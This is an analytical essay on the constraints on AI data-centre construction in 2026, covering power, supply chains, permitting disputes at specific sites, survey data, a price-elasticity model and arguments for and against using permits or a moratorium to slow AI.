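Satellite images can show what is missing at a particular site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses images and permit records to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that five American sites would reach 1 GW of total power during 2026. Epoch AI later put SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 and Meta's Prometheus at 676. These figures exclude cooling, so Abilene had almost certainly passed 1 GW of total power as well,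 and Prometheus was probably close.

Even so, Abilene was late. The first two buildings took only a year, but the next two missed their March date and were still not running in June. In April, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of the last two from July to November in its *Changelog* (2026). Permits were not the problem, as the developer, Crusoe, got one for a 360-megawatt gas plant there in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. New Carlisle, which uses grid power, passed 1 GW in March.

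OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2 GW because of financing disputes and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs (Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES*). Cleanview reports that Microsoft later took the capacity, so these problems did not stop the site.

Permits delayed Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. It was to run on two separate gas plants, each with a proposed limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and decided that the proposed limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision and ordered a hearing.

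Oracle withdrew the turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. In May federal regulators began a full review, which required the pipeline company to study other routes. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029. The project had a tenant and a well-funded developer, so permits were nearly the only thing holding it back.

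The constraint on a site can also change over time. The cloud company Nebius's data centre in New Jersey was supposed to have its first 50 megawatts ready in four months. Late suppliers and slow installation of cooling equipment stretched this to ten or eleven months, which is still very fast. Cleanview reports that the site then had trouble getting an air permit for its 400 megawatts of gas engines.

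At both Project Jupiter and the New Jersey site, the difficult permits were for the power supply. This problem could become more common. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, finds that sites that plan to supply some or all of their own power make up less than 10 percent of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Most of the gas-burning sites among them will also need air permits and pipelines.

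SemiAnalysis argues that local opposition often kills speculative proposals but rarely stops a well-funded project already under way. But its method makes early refusals hard to see, because its near-term forecast leaves out speculative projects. When a council refuses one, the forecast for 2026 doesn't change, and any loss would come in 2028 or later. In San Marcos, Texas, the council voted 5 to 2 against rezoning land for a $1.5 billion campus (Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*). No forecast for 2026 should have included that campus, but some of its capacity might have existed by the end of the decade.

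### What people in the industry blame

The law firm Foley & Lardner surveyed more than 100 American data-centre executives and experts, who could each name up to three main obstacles. These are some of the results in Farris, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Data Center Development Report*:

| Obstacle | Today | Between now and 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy availability | 48% | 54% |
| Supply chains | 38% | 20% |
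| Construction costs | 36% | 18% |
| Labour | 31% | 25% |
| Permitting | 26% | 16% |
| Zoning | 17% | 15% |
| Demand for AI products | 10% | 23% |
| Community opposition | 8% | 10% |
| Financing | 6% | 8% |

Permitting looks like a moderate problem partly because the survey listed permitting, zoning and community opposition as separate answers, and someone worried about a hostile county board could choose any of them. Between 26 and 51 percent of respondents must have chosen at least one of the three, depending on how much the groups overlapped, so local and environmental approval may rank as high as energy.

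The answers also varied by respondents' jobs. Among developers, who have to obtain the permits, 53 percent named permitting, while 65 percent of equipment and technology providers named supply chains. When Foley & Lardner asked at which stage deals most often break down or stall for lack of cooperation, 48 percent of respondents chose regulation and permitting. Both results can be true, because power may delay most projects while a refused permit is more likely to end one.

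A smaller survey, Sitetracker's *What's Blocking Data Center Development at Scale?*, found that 42 percent of executives named shortages of labour and equipment as obstacles, and 34 percent named delays in permitting or access to power. Because the survey combines permitting with access to power, it doesn't show how many executives would have named permitting alone.

Goldman Sachs also finds that shortages of labour and supplies are the most common causes of delay. Oracle has reportedly delayed several sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because it lacked skilled workers and materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major makers of electrical equipment have already sold three to four years' output of their main products. One small transformer part takes three to five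 years to arrive. Faster permits would not shorten these waits, except where a developer needs its permits to get a loan for equipment.

Evidence is mixed on whether a lack of financing limits building. In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading AI companies. Investors had committed nearly $50 billion to sites and chips for Anthropic, much of it when the company's annual revenue was still around $9 billion. They charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the chip loan, which Broadcom had partly guaranteed, and 8.5 percent on a riskier part without a guarantee. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, called capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI and The Information may disagree only because they were considering different borrowers. Financing could become a wider problem if the late-2026 falls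 in rents and share prices continue.

Power and the equipment that delivers it seem to have been the most common limit in 2026, with chips and labour close behind. Permits were the binding limit for a minority of the large projects due that year. They matter more for sites due in 2028 and later, because developers are now seeking land, air permits and pipelines for those sites. Data Center Frontier reports that the property firm CBRE already considers winning community support as much of a constraint as obtaining power. CBRE also finds that sites in northern Virginia with both planning approval and secure power have become more valuable, a sign that approval is hard to get, since buyers would otherwise pay extra only for the power.

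### What a limit does to prices

When permits do bind, computing becomes scarcer and its price rises until customers want no more than is available. With a constant elasticity ε, the new price divided by the old one is:

P₂ / P₁ = (Q₂ / Q₁)^(−1/ε)

If capacity is 10 percent lower than it would have been, Q₂ / Q₁ is 0.9. The table uses elasticities of 1.1 and 0.5, both within the range researchers have measured. The last column is for an existing site with 1 GW of computing equipment that was earning $38 billion a year, based on the B200 rent in late November.

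| Elasticity | Rise in price | Change in total spending on computing | Extra revenue for the existing site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 10% | Down 1% | $3.8 billion a year |
| 0.5 | 23% | Up 11% | $8.9 billion a year |

Owners of running data centres gain at either elasticity, because they sell the same amount at a higher price. If they have already let their chips at a fixed rent, the gain goes to the tenant until the lease ends. Developers with approved but unbuilt sites can sell them for more. Customers pay more, and newcomers without sites find it harder to compete. Chip makers probably lose too, because there are fewer new data centres to buy their chips for. Five hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a strict limit on new sites would protect some of the companies its supporters most want to restrain.

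Blocking a tenth of new projects would have a smaller effect than the table suggests, because existing sites would keep operating. Goldman Sachs expects American data-centre capacity to grow from about 45 GW at the end of 2025 to 95 GW at the end of 2027. If a tenth of those additions never opened, total capacity would be about 5 percent lower. Prices would rise by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 1.1, or 11 percent at 0.5. We can't tell from Data Center Watch's counts how close the real loss is to a tenth, because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones.

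Owners can also get more computing from the sites they have. Suppose a limit reduces the available power from 100 units to 90, and new chips do twice as much work per watt as old ones. Replacing the chips that use about 11 percent of the remaining power would restore the lost computing. A limit on sites therefore makes efficient chips more valuable, and the limit's effect weakens with each new generation of chips.

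### Permits as a way to slow AI

Some people want to limit data centres because of what AI might do, regardless of how the buildings affect their neighbours. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres across the United States until national safeguards are in place. Their bill has not become law, and in December 2026 Congress sent the president a different bill that would make some energy and data-centre projects easier to build.

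Supporters of a moratorium argue that AI is changing work and society faster than lawmakers can respond, and that its benefits are going mainly to the very rich. They also want to protect households from higher electricity bills and pollution. A halt that lasts until safeguards are in place would give AI companies a reason to accept regulation, since they could not expand until Congress acted. But if Congress could not agree on safeguards, the halt would continue.

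Opponents point out that companies would build abroad. A national law would stop a developer from moving to the next county, but not to Canada. Data Center Frontier reports that Meta is already planning a $13 billion development in Alberta and Amazon a $4.3 billion campus there. Singapore's pause helped to fill Johor with data centres, which shows how quickly this can happen when a neighbour has land and power. Limits on chip exports could prevent some of this construction, because sites abroad need the same chips.

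Chinese companies would not have to stop building during an American pause. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that pace, a site like Horinger would need about 27 months to match Colossus 2's current capacity. China would probably take longer, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The United States would therefore be unlikely to lose its lead in large sites during a one-year pause, but it might during a pause of several years.

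The third objection is that everyone who uses computing would pay higher prices, including hospitals and universities. The leading AI developers might be affected least. Epoch AI estimates that other users have more than half of the world's AI computing power, so the leading developers could keep expanding for some time by outbidding them.

How much a construction limit would slow AI also depends on where progress comes from. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If each GB200 chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment can do 10^26 in about two and a half days. Several existing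 sites are large enough for such training runs, so a ban on new buildings would not prevent them.

However, Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each experiment needs chips. A limit on construction would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, but less directly and after a delay. Anthropic could move chips from customers to research, but less than a third of its computing spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it stopped serving them altogether, its research computing would grow by less than half, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

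Suppose a developer's computing power triples every year, and better algorithms also triple what it can do with each chip. Its effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If it gets no more chips but algorithms improve as before, the same gain takes two years. If the chip shortage also halves the pace of algorithmic progress, it takes four. Kaplan's view that algorithms have contributed more than computing power implies that freezing the chip supply would cause a shorter delay than in this example, unless the freeze seriously disrupted research. The size of the effect is very uncertain because nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

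Refusing permits is also a slow way to limit computing power. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so refusing a new site in 2026 might not reduce computing power until about 2030. Halting all construction, including half-finished sites, would take effect sooner, but companies that already had approval would suffer large losses. Neither measure would limit what developers do with the chips they are already running.
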